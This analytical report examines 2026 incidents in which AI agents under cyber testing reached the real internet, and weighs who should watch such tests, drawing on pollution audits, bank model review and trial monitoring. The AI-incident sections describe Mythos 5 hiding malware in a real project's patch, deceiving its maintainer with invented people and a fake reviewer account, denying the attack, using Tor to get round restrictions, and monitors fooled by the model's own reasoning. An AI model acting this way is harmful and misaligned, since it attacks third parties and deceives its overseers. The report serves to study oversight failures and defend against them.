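| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor with the model's reasoning | Missed it (flagged about 1% of actions) | Caught it | Caught it (about 50% of actions during the attack) |
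| The same monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Flagged nothing | Not reported |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 7% | 55% |
| New live blocking monitors | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and so treated the activity as permitted. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input fixed this, but the monitor would then miss cases like the research model's. It caught that incident only after the model wrote about the harm it was causing, because the model's commands alone looked harmless. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and examining any run that either version flagged, would have caught both incidents.

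This would cause more false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either version on normal cyber tests. Its product filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet, because hacking was the task. A monitor that flags half of a model's actions may therefore be flagging permitted attacks.

Auto mode, which checks each of an AI coding agent's actions before it runs, shows the opposite danger because it let nearly all of the research model's attack through. This was possibly because its instructions were not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. That context reduces false alarms, but it also provided an innocent explanation for the attack.

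The live monitors look for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When they detect either, they block the action, end the task and alert a person. They probably did better because they check for something narrower. Whether a machine has reached a public address doesn't depend on how the model interprets its task. But Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents, so catching those incidents is a weak test, as it was for OpenAI's monitor.

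### Correct alarms that people dismissed

Human reviewers elsewhere at Anthropic made a similar mistake with the practice tasks used to train its models. Automated monitors check these tasks for flaws, such as opportunities to cheat, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or whether reviewers were judging tasks they had built themselves.

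By the spring of 2026, staff were producing these tasks faster than the company could vet them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks. It is now making flags harder to dismiss, and it expects to work more closely with the tasks' owners to make the monitors more precise. The owners know best whether a flag is mistaken, but they also have the most reason to conclude that it is. As a safeguard, someone else could recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags, which would take little effort.

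Cyber tests are even harder to review because breaches are so rare. If one run in 10,000 contains a breach, a monitor that catches every breach but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs raises about 100 false alarms for each real one, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Irregular says breaches are also hard to spot in its logs, which are full of suspicious activity because models are supposed to attack. It says most breaches occurred late, often after hundreds of turns.

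This explains well why staff struggled to spot the attacks by reading the logs, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why nobody noticed the open connection. In a network meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a breach, and a simple network rule can detect it. Detection becomes difficult only if a test deliberately allows some internet access.

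### What partners now have to do

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes these practices as tougher rules for testers, but none of them clearly requires a separate observer.

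| Requirement | Does it demand a separate observer? |
|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and verify the setup before every evaluation | No. The builder may verify its own work |
| Before the real runs, have the model look for ways out under close human supervision | No. The supervisors may belong to the design team |
| Confirm that the task can be solved in principle | No |
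| State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt | No, but it gives any observer a scope to check against |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves the scope | No. This is more monitoring, and the person alerted may be a designer |
| If a test needs internet access, work out with Anthropic whether out-of-scope runs can be reliably detected and halted | Partly. A second organisation takes part, but it is the one that wants the result |

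The monitoring rule is still a substantial change, because it requires the exercise to end if there is a breach, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff were free to let their run continue in June. The rule also requires the monitor to know the scope of the exercise.

Anthropic now wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The false claim gave the models a reason to think that any internet they found was simulated. An instruction applies whether or not the models have internet access.

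The rules keep one weakness of the old arrangement, because they let the same people build the sandbox, verify it, set up the monitor and answer its alerts. Anthropic also promises more rigorous checks of its vendors but doesn't say who will do them. It could fix much of this by requiring that the people who test the sandbox and receive the alerts have no part in building the test.

Irregular's own plans come closer to this. It is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, containment and control of the models, and it is expanding its manual review of what the models do. If the team's members don't build tests, the team would be a non-participating internal group. Irregular hasn't said whom the team will report to or whether it can halt a run.

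### One partner behind several developers' incidents

Kelly (2026) reports in *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* that Irregular was the common source of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Record, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. OpenAI confirmed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated from it. One model compromised a website with the same name as its fictional target. Google DeepMind also uses Irregular to test its models.

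Irregular says its engineers normally check that a fictional company name isn't already in use, but they missed a little-known real domain. Models from several customers then mistook it for part of the test. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports this explanation and the company's view that fully testing cyber capabilities requires internet access. Irregular now wants to recheck names before each run, because someone can register a new domain at any time.

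Irregular says that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic reported in July that its three incidents each involved a different scenario, and it later found a fourth incident in another scenario. The name collision explains the Opus 4.7 attack but not the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. The Record quotes a critic who accused Irregular of using wordplay to obscure a deeper issue. A spokesperson for the company told The Record that there had been no sandbox escape. That is defensible if "escape" means breaking through a barrier, but the distinction matters little to the organisations that the models attacked.

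Three developers with separate staff and models were thus relying on one company's belief about its network. If each had hired a different builder, one builder's mistake would have affected fewer models, though each builder could have made its own mistake.

Irregular was also in the best position to notice the problem, because it served all the customers whose models were attacking the same outside website, while each developer could see only its own runs. During one of its attacks, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. An observer with access to the network traffic from all of Irregular's tests might have seen that different customers' models were attacking the same site, but no such observer is known to have existed.

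### Questions from Congress

Casar sent Anthropic a list of questions on 10 August. The company replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar called the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair for the monitoring in place at the time, which had missed the January incident for about seven months.

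A week later, Anthropic answered some of his questions in its September assessment. He had asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth. It also published the results of its resampling experiments and the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of its analysis.

But the assessment left open the questions most relevant to oversight. Casar wanted to know whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic has said that neither company was aware of the misconfiguration, but someone may still have seen a strange connection and thought it unimportant. If nobody was responsible for the logs, the remedy is to appoint someone, but a second reader with different information might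 help more if somebody read them and saw nothing wrong. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, and Anthropic has published no reply to his second letter.

### METR's review has not appeared

By 9 September, Anthropic had announced that METR would investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had proposed letting METR run the relevant models. These terms are broader than those at OpenAI, where the company set the dates and the investigators couldn't run the main model. But Anthropic's terms don't clearly cover Irregular's records or staff, and METR may be unable to establish how the misunderstanding arose without access to both.

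METR had not published the review by early November. On 5 November it released a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

METR's other work for Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) stated that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but had made no redactions. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The same month, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described much wider access to the company's systems.

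Even with wider access, METR could not publish everything it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers couldn't check the reasoning. Redactions may be less of a problem for the incident review, since evidence about a misconfigured network should contain fewer research secrets. Anthropic's September description of the agreement covers METR's access and time but not who decides what METR may publish.

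METR also designs and runs its own tests, so it can make the same mistakes that it investigates at AI companies. After an initial scan, METR (2026) reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update.

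## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: a security team that did not run the evaluation

An evaluator with no product to sell can make the same mistakes. In late July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing attacked real software projects and tried to deceive the people who ran them. AISI's security team raised the alarm, not the team running the evaluation.

### A hard task and an open connection

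AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that mimic an organisation's real systems. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) describes the two versions of the range used in July. In the easier version, the agent starts inside the target network, and in the harder one it has to break in first. To compare the two versions, the team ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to take over three connected environments and retrieve a flag. It worked in a virtual machine, without a person approving its steps, until it succeeded or used up its budget.

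AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, although the agents could have solved both versions without it. A tester has good reasons to allow access, because a real attacker can download tools, and a fixed toolkit might have revealed the intended solution or understated the agents' abilities. But the risk fell on people who had nothing to do with the test.

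According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but set no explicit limits on internet use. In some runs of the harder version, the prompt also wrongly listed the intended entry point as out of scope, which left the agent with no permitted way in. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that this error affected the two most serious runs. The error can't fully explain why agents exceeded their scope, because some did so even with correct instructions.

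AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters, both of which AISI describes as common practice in the field. Willison wrote with hindsight, but he was also free of the evaluators' habits.

### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave, because the runs influenced each other. One Mythos 5 agent left a GitHub credential in public view. Agents in other runs, which were supposed to be isolated from it, found the credential, took over the account and left each other instructions there. A reader of one transcript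 at a time could easily have missed this cooperation.

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional range, found a real open-source project and wrongly concluded it was connected to the task. It hid malware in what looked like a bug fix so that the range would download the updated software. When the project's maintainer didn't accept the change, it tried to persuade him with emails from invented people and praise from a second account posing as an independent reviewer.

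Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, recognised the malware and warned the maintainer (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). He had run the code in an isolated container, where the agent briefly gained control. After his warning, the agent still had time to deny everything, vouch for itself from the second account and replace the malware with a new version. AISI ended every run within an hour of its own alert, so Demir probably spotted the attack first.

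He was in effect a blinded observer, because he didn't know there was a test and so had no reason to think that malicious code might be part of an exercise.

### Days to notice, an hour to stop

The agent in the worst run used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. This triggered AISI's alert.

| When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
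| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Saturday 25 July | AISI started the runs |
| By the early hours of Monday 27 July | The worst run had begun |
| Tuesday 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor |
| Minutes later | The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity and soon found the malicious code on GitHub |
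| Within an hour of the alert | AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines |
| Later that day | AISI disabled access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 3 August | AISI told OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI published its findings |

AISI's blog post dates the behaviour to 25–28 July but gives no hour for the first unsanctioned action. If that action happened on 25 July, AISI took between just over two days and three and a half days to notice it. The start time of the worst run is also inferred from its length and the time by which AISI had stopped everything.

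Nobody was reviewing the agents' actions as they happened, and AISI had no monitor that could block them. Any other checks the evaluation staff made over the weekend and on Monday, such as looking at scores or crashed runs, didn't lead them to the problem.

The transcripts already contained warnings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Such warnings are harder to find in long runs. Pignati explains that an AI model periodically summarises an agent's earlier reasoning to save space, which can turn a suspicion that someone is real into false certainty that they are simulated. An observer who opened the transcript late in the run would not see the earlier suspicion.

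Once the evaluators looked, they found the problem quickly, and they don't appear to have defended their test. The blog post says only that "we" stopped the evaluations, so it doesn't show whether the security team could have stopped them over the evaluators' objections. Malware aimed at a stranger's project was also much less ambiguous than the port sweep that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated in June. AISI's staff had also had a week to read about Hugging Face, which should have made them quicker to believe that an agent had attacked a real target.

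### Different people or different instruments?

The incident seems to show a non-participating internal group doing its job. The security team had a different duty from the evaluators, watched network traffic rather than progress on the task, and raised an alarm that led to a halt. It would fit the definition of a non-participating group less well if it had approved the open internet connection beforehand, and the blog post doesn't say who did. At OpenAI in June, responders also traced an alert to the right test, but the run continued.

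However, the evaluators might have done just as well with the same alert, since they began their review within minutes of receiving it and recognised what they saw. Security staff with only the transcripts would have had to search 212,840 messages, most of them about hacking that the test permitted. Access to network data therefore explains the detection better than who received the data.

The network monitoring wasn't very good either. AISI traces the alert to the agent's use of Tor and mentions no alert from the rest of the activity, so the alert was arguably lucky. GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with six outside network services and defeated four CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. A Mythos 5 agent had published package data that ran its code in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have continued until its budget ran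 out.

Still, the security team probably had the useful instrument because of its job. The evaluators had switched on the internet themselves, so they expected to see outgoing traffic. A team responsible for catching intruders and leaks has a reason to care about Tor whatever the test is for. Separate observers may therefore help mainly because they have a different job and choose different instruments. Much of that benefit would disappear if they had to rely on the design team's dashboard.

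AISI or a developer could test this with planted violations. In each test, it could send either network alerts or transcripts to either the evaluators or security staff, then compare how many violations each group catches and how quickly it reacts. The July incident provides evidence about only one of these four combinations.

A similar alert had occurred in an earlier AISI study. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, published shortly before the July runs, reports that five models in that study broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. One model set off a security alert when it used an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. It was working on a task that AISI had misconfigured and that nobody could have solved.

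On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's evaluators again ran a test that combined an impossible task with an open internet connection. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The earlier alert may have helped protect AISI's own systems, but it didn't prevent the evaluators from running another test with the same weaknesses. OpenAI had a similar gap when it repaired its package store and restarted its tests.

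### The interests of a public tester

AISI doesn't profit when a model looks safe, so it lacks the developers' most obvious conflict of interest. But like any test designer, it wants to finish its runs. Its task is also to find out the most a model can do, and a test that understates this has failed, so in this respect its incentive is the opposite of a developer's. This favours permissive conditions, including internet access that the test doesn't strictly need.

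AISI also depends on the companies, which give it access voluntarily and let it switch off their filters only because they trust it as a testing partner. On the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. The review was a sensible response to two incidents at outside testers, but it means that a public body that reports its own mistakes may find its next test harder to arrange. The same could happen if it offends a developer.

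There is no sign that this made AISI hide the incident. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the first day but waited six days before telling OpenAI. AISI may have needed the time to establish which models had done what, since it was still working through all 122 runs. Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident on 29 July.

AISI also has a reputation to protect, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*) and its failures can embarrass a minister. In its blog post, AISI calls the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and says that it found the behaviour through its own procedures. That description is generous, since the test was meant to compare two cyber ranges. AISI also concedes in the post that general monitoring picked up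 the traffic after the fact and that purpose-built monitoring could have caught it sooner.

Overall, AISI was frank. Within a week it had disclosed the prompt error, the lack of live monitoring and its outdated judgement about internet access, while OpenAI took five weeks to disclose its early warnings. AISI has also disagreed with a developer in public. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. AISI would probably have kept that disagreement private if its main concern were pleasing its suppliers.

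### New controls and an unfinished review

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

- Internet access: staff must now justify it for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests most likely to produce an attack had been the exception.
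- Monitoring: AISI now monitors evaluations as they run. Its plan in August was for an AI model to review actions before they take effect, and to flag or block those outside the scope.
- Test design: AISI promised checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. It also set out to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its scope.

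The network controls are probably the most dependable of these, because they don't require anyone to interpret what an agent is doing. The monitor's task is harder because permitted and forbidden hacking can look alike. The August plan also doesn't specify who will respond to the monitor's alerts. If the evaluators do, AISI will have better monitoring tools but no more independent oversight. It should therefore keep sending the general network alerts to the security team, even if the new monitor seems to make them redundant.

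AISI also looked for older incidents, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing nearly four million messages. AISI had warned in the cheating study that its AI monitor could miss cases, so a scan that found no incidents would still leave some doubt.

AISI turned to METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's agents, for an outside view. In August the two were still working out the scope of the review, and neither has published a result. METR runs similar tests, so it will understand the technical choices but may also accept some of the same risks as normal. A reviewer from ordinary network security might question those risks more readily.

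The secrecy objection to outside observers also applies to reviewers, because the review could require AISI to hand over transcripts that contain working attacks. METR has reported two security near-misses of its own in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

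### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated maintainers

In September, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers, the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had tried in July. This time the whole setting was simulated, including the maintainers, so the attacks could not reach a real project.

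OpenAI had concluded that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the company's own simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct, because everyday coding gives a model far fewer reasons to attack anyone than a cyber test does. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but not that it will stay within its scope everywhere. Having outsiders design tests helped here because AISI chose a different scenario, which it could not have done by observing OpenAI's tests.

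Simulation makes an observer's mistakes much less harmful, but it can distort the result. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its own alignment tests can show.

Somebody also has to verify that the simulation has no way out, which nobody had done for the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic.

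## How other fields separate the watchers from the watched

Pollution regulators, banks and medical researchers have also had to decide who should check work when someone has an interest in it passing. An experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution inspectors. At banks, staff review financial models that other people built, and clinical trials use committees that can recommend ending a trial.

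### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, a plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution from its chimney and drains. The auditor reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Plants chose and paid their own auditors, under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But prices suggested that auditors were doing little of the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees.

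Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 of them entered the new system for two years and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
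- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

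Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-check readings exceeded it. They had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously good, for 73% of plants, while only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range.

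Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Since about 44% of the re-checked readings exceeded the limit, the auditors had hidden roughly two violations in three. (The researchers did not choose these plants entirely at random, because they gave priority to auditors who worked under both systems.)

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many plants just below the limit for airborne particles. It also did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit, which was roughly 30% in both groups.

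In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. An AI evaluator's reputation is therefore limited evidence about any particular evaluation. Readers also need to know who picked the evaluator, who paid and who could check the result.

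Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

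The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why the experiment cannot pick out one cause

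Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their comparison measures the combined effect. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates. Some combinations would also make no sense, since nobody can pay for accuracy without measuring it.

The safeguards also depend on each other. Plants that can choose their auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee is flat. If an outsider assigns the auditor but nobody re-checks the readings, the auditor can keep the fee, skip the measurements and accept a bribe for a good report.

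The timing of changes in reported pollution gives some evidence on the effect of accuracy pay. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the estimate is valid only if nothing else changed abruptly that season. More money alone does not explain the auditors' better work, because audit firms that worked under both systems had that money at all their plants but improved only at some.

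METR refused payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite. The Gujarat reform changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen, so the experiment can't show how much changing payment alone achieves.

### Assigning auditors to AI tests

AI developers could pay into a common fund that hires evaluators at a fixed rate and assigns them by lot. The rate would need to be high enough to cover the work, because an evaluator who competes on price has a reason to read fewer transcripts. In Gujarat, the researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though the benefits figure depends on rough estimates of the harm done by pollution.

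Transcripts should be easier to re-check than chimney emissions. Emissions can change between visits, so an honest auditor and an honest re-checker may get different readings. The second reader of a stored transcript sees exactly what the first one saw, unless the agent falsified the output or edited the file.

But breaches are much rarer than false pollution readings. With 20% of readings re-checked, an auditor who falsified ten would have had an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. If one run in 10,000 contains a breach, re-checking 20% of runs has only a 20% chance of including that run. A scheme that pays AI observers for accuracy would therefore have to rely mostly on planted violations, where the organiser knows the right answer.

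The small number of evaluators is a harder problem. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at plants in the study. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a frontier model's attack stayed within scope, and several of them already work with more than one developer. If a lottery chose between four evaluators, a developer would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with all of them. Developers would also object to handing working exploits and trade secrets to whichever organisation the lottery picked. The fund could clear a pool of evaluators in advance, but this would shrink the pool further.

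Gujarat's plants knew the date of each audit and could run their filters harder that day. Unannounced re-checks reduced this problem. An AI model may also behave better if it finds signs of a monitor, so testers should keep the monitor out of the prompt and off the machines that the model can inspect. Occasional surprise checks aren't enough, though, because the model may attack somebody during a single unwatched run.

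The reform also worked slowly. Auditors visited three times a year and filed their reports the following February. A better payment system could make an evaluator's report more honest, but it would not stop a run in progress.

### Effective challenge inside banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. Someone who builds such a model, or earns a bonus from trades it permits, may be slow to find its errors. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, therefore issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which sets out how banks should check their models. The guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

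The guidance is built around "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This takes three things:

- Incentives. Reviewers have more reason to object if they are separate from the model's developers, and if their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism.
- Competence. They need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model themselves.
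- Influence. They need explicit authority, standing within the organisation and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

A model's users can also challenge it, and they often know better than a reviewer whether its output matches reality. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warn that users' challenges tend to be "asymmetric", because users are less likely to question an error that benefits them. An AI test has the same problem if its designers investigate every unexpected score of zero but accept high scores.

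Discussions of independence can easily overlook the observer's influence. A design team could still ignore an observer who had no part in the design, no financial stake, a separate manager and no knowledge of the expected result. The OpenAI staff who investigated the June alert were evidently competent but may have lacked influence.

### How JPMorgan got around its own limits

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can pay their debts, even though it had risk models, limits and people to review them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the loss to a very large bet by the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. The subcommittee found that the bank routinely disregarded breaches of its risk limits and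 that staff manipulated models to make the risk look smaller.

One of those limits used value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. When the office went over its limit in January 2012, the bank temporarily raised the limit and then approved a new model. The new model halved the risk estimate overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor website's summary of the Senate findings. The office was back under its limit without reducing its bet, and it used the extra room to take on more risk.

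A separate group had reviewed the new model. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the investment office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The office that wanted the model could influence its reviewers even though it had no authority over them.

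Other warnings were no more effective. A different risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to the eventual figure, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed it as "garbage". Insider Monkey reports that by mid-April the office had been over another limit for 71 days.

One failure can't show how often internal review works, because losses that good reviewers prevent don't become scandals. The US guidance was also only nine months old when the bank approved the model, so this was an early test of it. Even so, the case shows that a separate review group is not enough if the people under review can rush it or change how the bank measures their risk.

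An AI company could make the same mistake with an alert. Suppose a model contacts an unfamiliar server during a test, and the team that designed the test responds by adding the address to its list of simulated machines. This clears the alert, and the team may be right about the address, but it has changed the rule its own test had just broken. A simple remedy is to prevent the team from widening the test's scope or loosening the monitor while an alert is open, unless someone outside the team agrees.

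The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate breaches of risk limits and any model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. The equivalent in an AI test would be to investigate any change that is followed by a sharp drop in alerts, even though the change might be an improvement that removes false alarms.

### The replacement for SR 11-7

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But it says the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure".

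JPMorgan's experience supports part of this, since the bank had the right reporting structure on paper and still approved a bad model. But an outsider can quickly check a reporting line, and would have to repeat much of a review to judge whether it was rigorous. A bank can therefore more easily claim to have met a rule that requires only rigour. Under the new text, banks should still watch for conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

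The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though the regulators plan to ask banks how they use these systems. AI developers can borrow its principles, but the regulators have not yet said how these should apply to an AI agent.

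### Validating a sandbox

Bank reviewers usually check a model before its first use, and this practice should transfer well. Staff who did not build a sandbox could try to get out of it before the first run, and would have the power to refuse approval. At Irregular, this would have exposed the open connection. The check can take hours or days because no live breach is continuing in the meantime. It is also easier to arrange than an outside audit because secrets stay inside the company.

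The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely when this happens. AI testers often face tight release deadlines, so the exception could easily become the normal procedure. An AI company that copied the exception could require that an unvalidated sandbox have no physical or virtual connection to the internet.

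Bank regulators also warn about several models depending on the same assumption. Irregular's customers had this problem. Each could have validated its own prompts and software perfectly and still missed the shared fault.

Finding qualified reviewers is harder at an AI company than at a large bank. The people best able to attack a sandbox may be the ones who build sandboxes, and a small testing firm may have nobody to spare. If teams checked each other's work, each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

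The traders who depend on a bank's risk model might look for gaps in its controls, but the model itself doesn't. An AI agent can spend thirty hours searching for a weakness that a reviewer missed in two days. So although validation before a run reduces the number of breaches, someone still has to watch the run and be able to stop it.

### Committees that watch clinical trials

Medical researchers sometimes learn during a trial that the treatment is killing people, so many large trials have a data monitoring committee that reviews the results as they accumulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2006 on how these committees should work, and proposed an update in 2024.

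The committee's members include doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. They should not run the trial or have a serious financial stake in its result. The sponsor, usually the company or public agency that pays for the trial, normally appoints the members and may pay them, so the committee would not meet the Gujarat reform's standard on its strictest reading.

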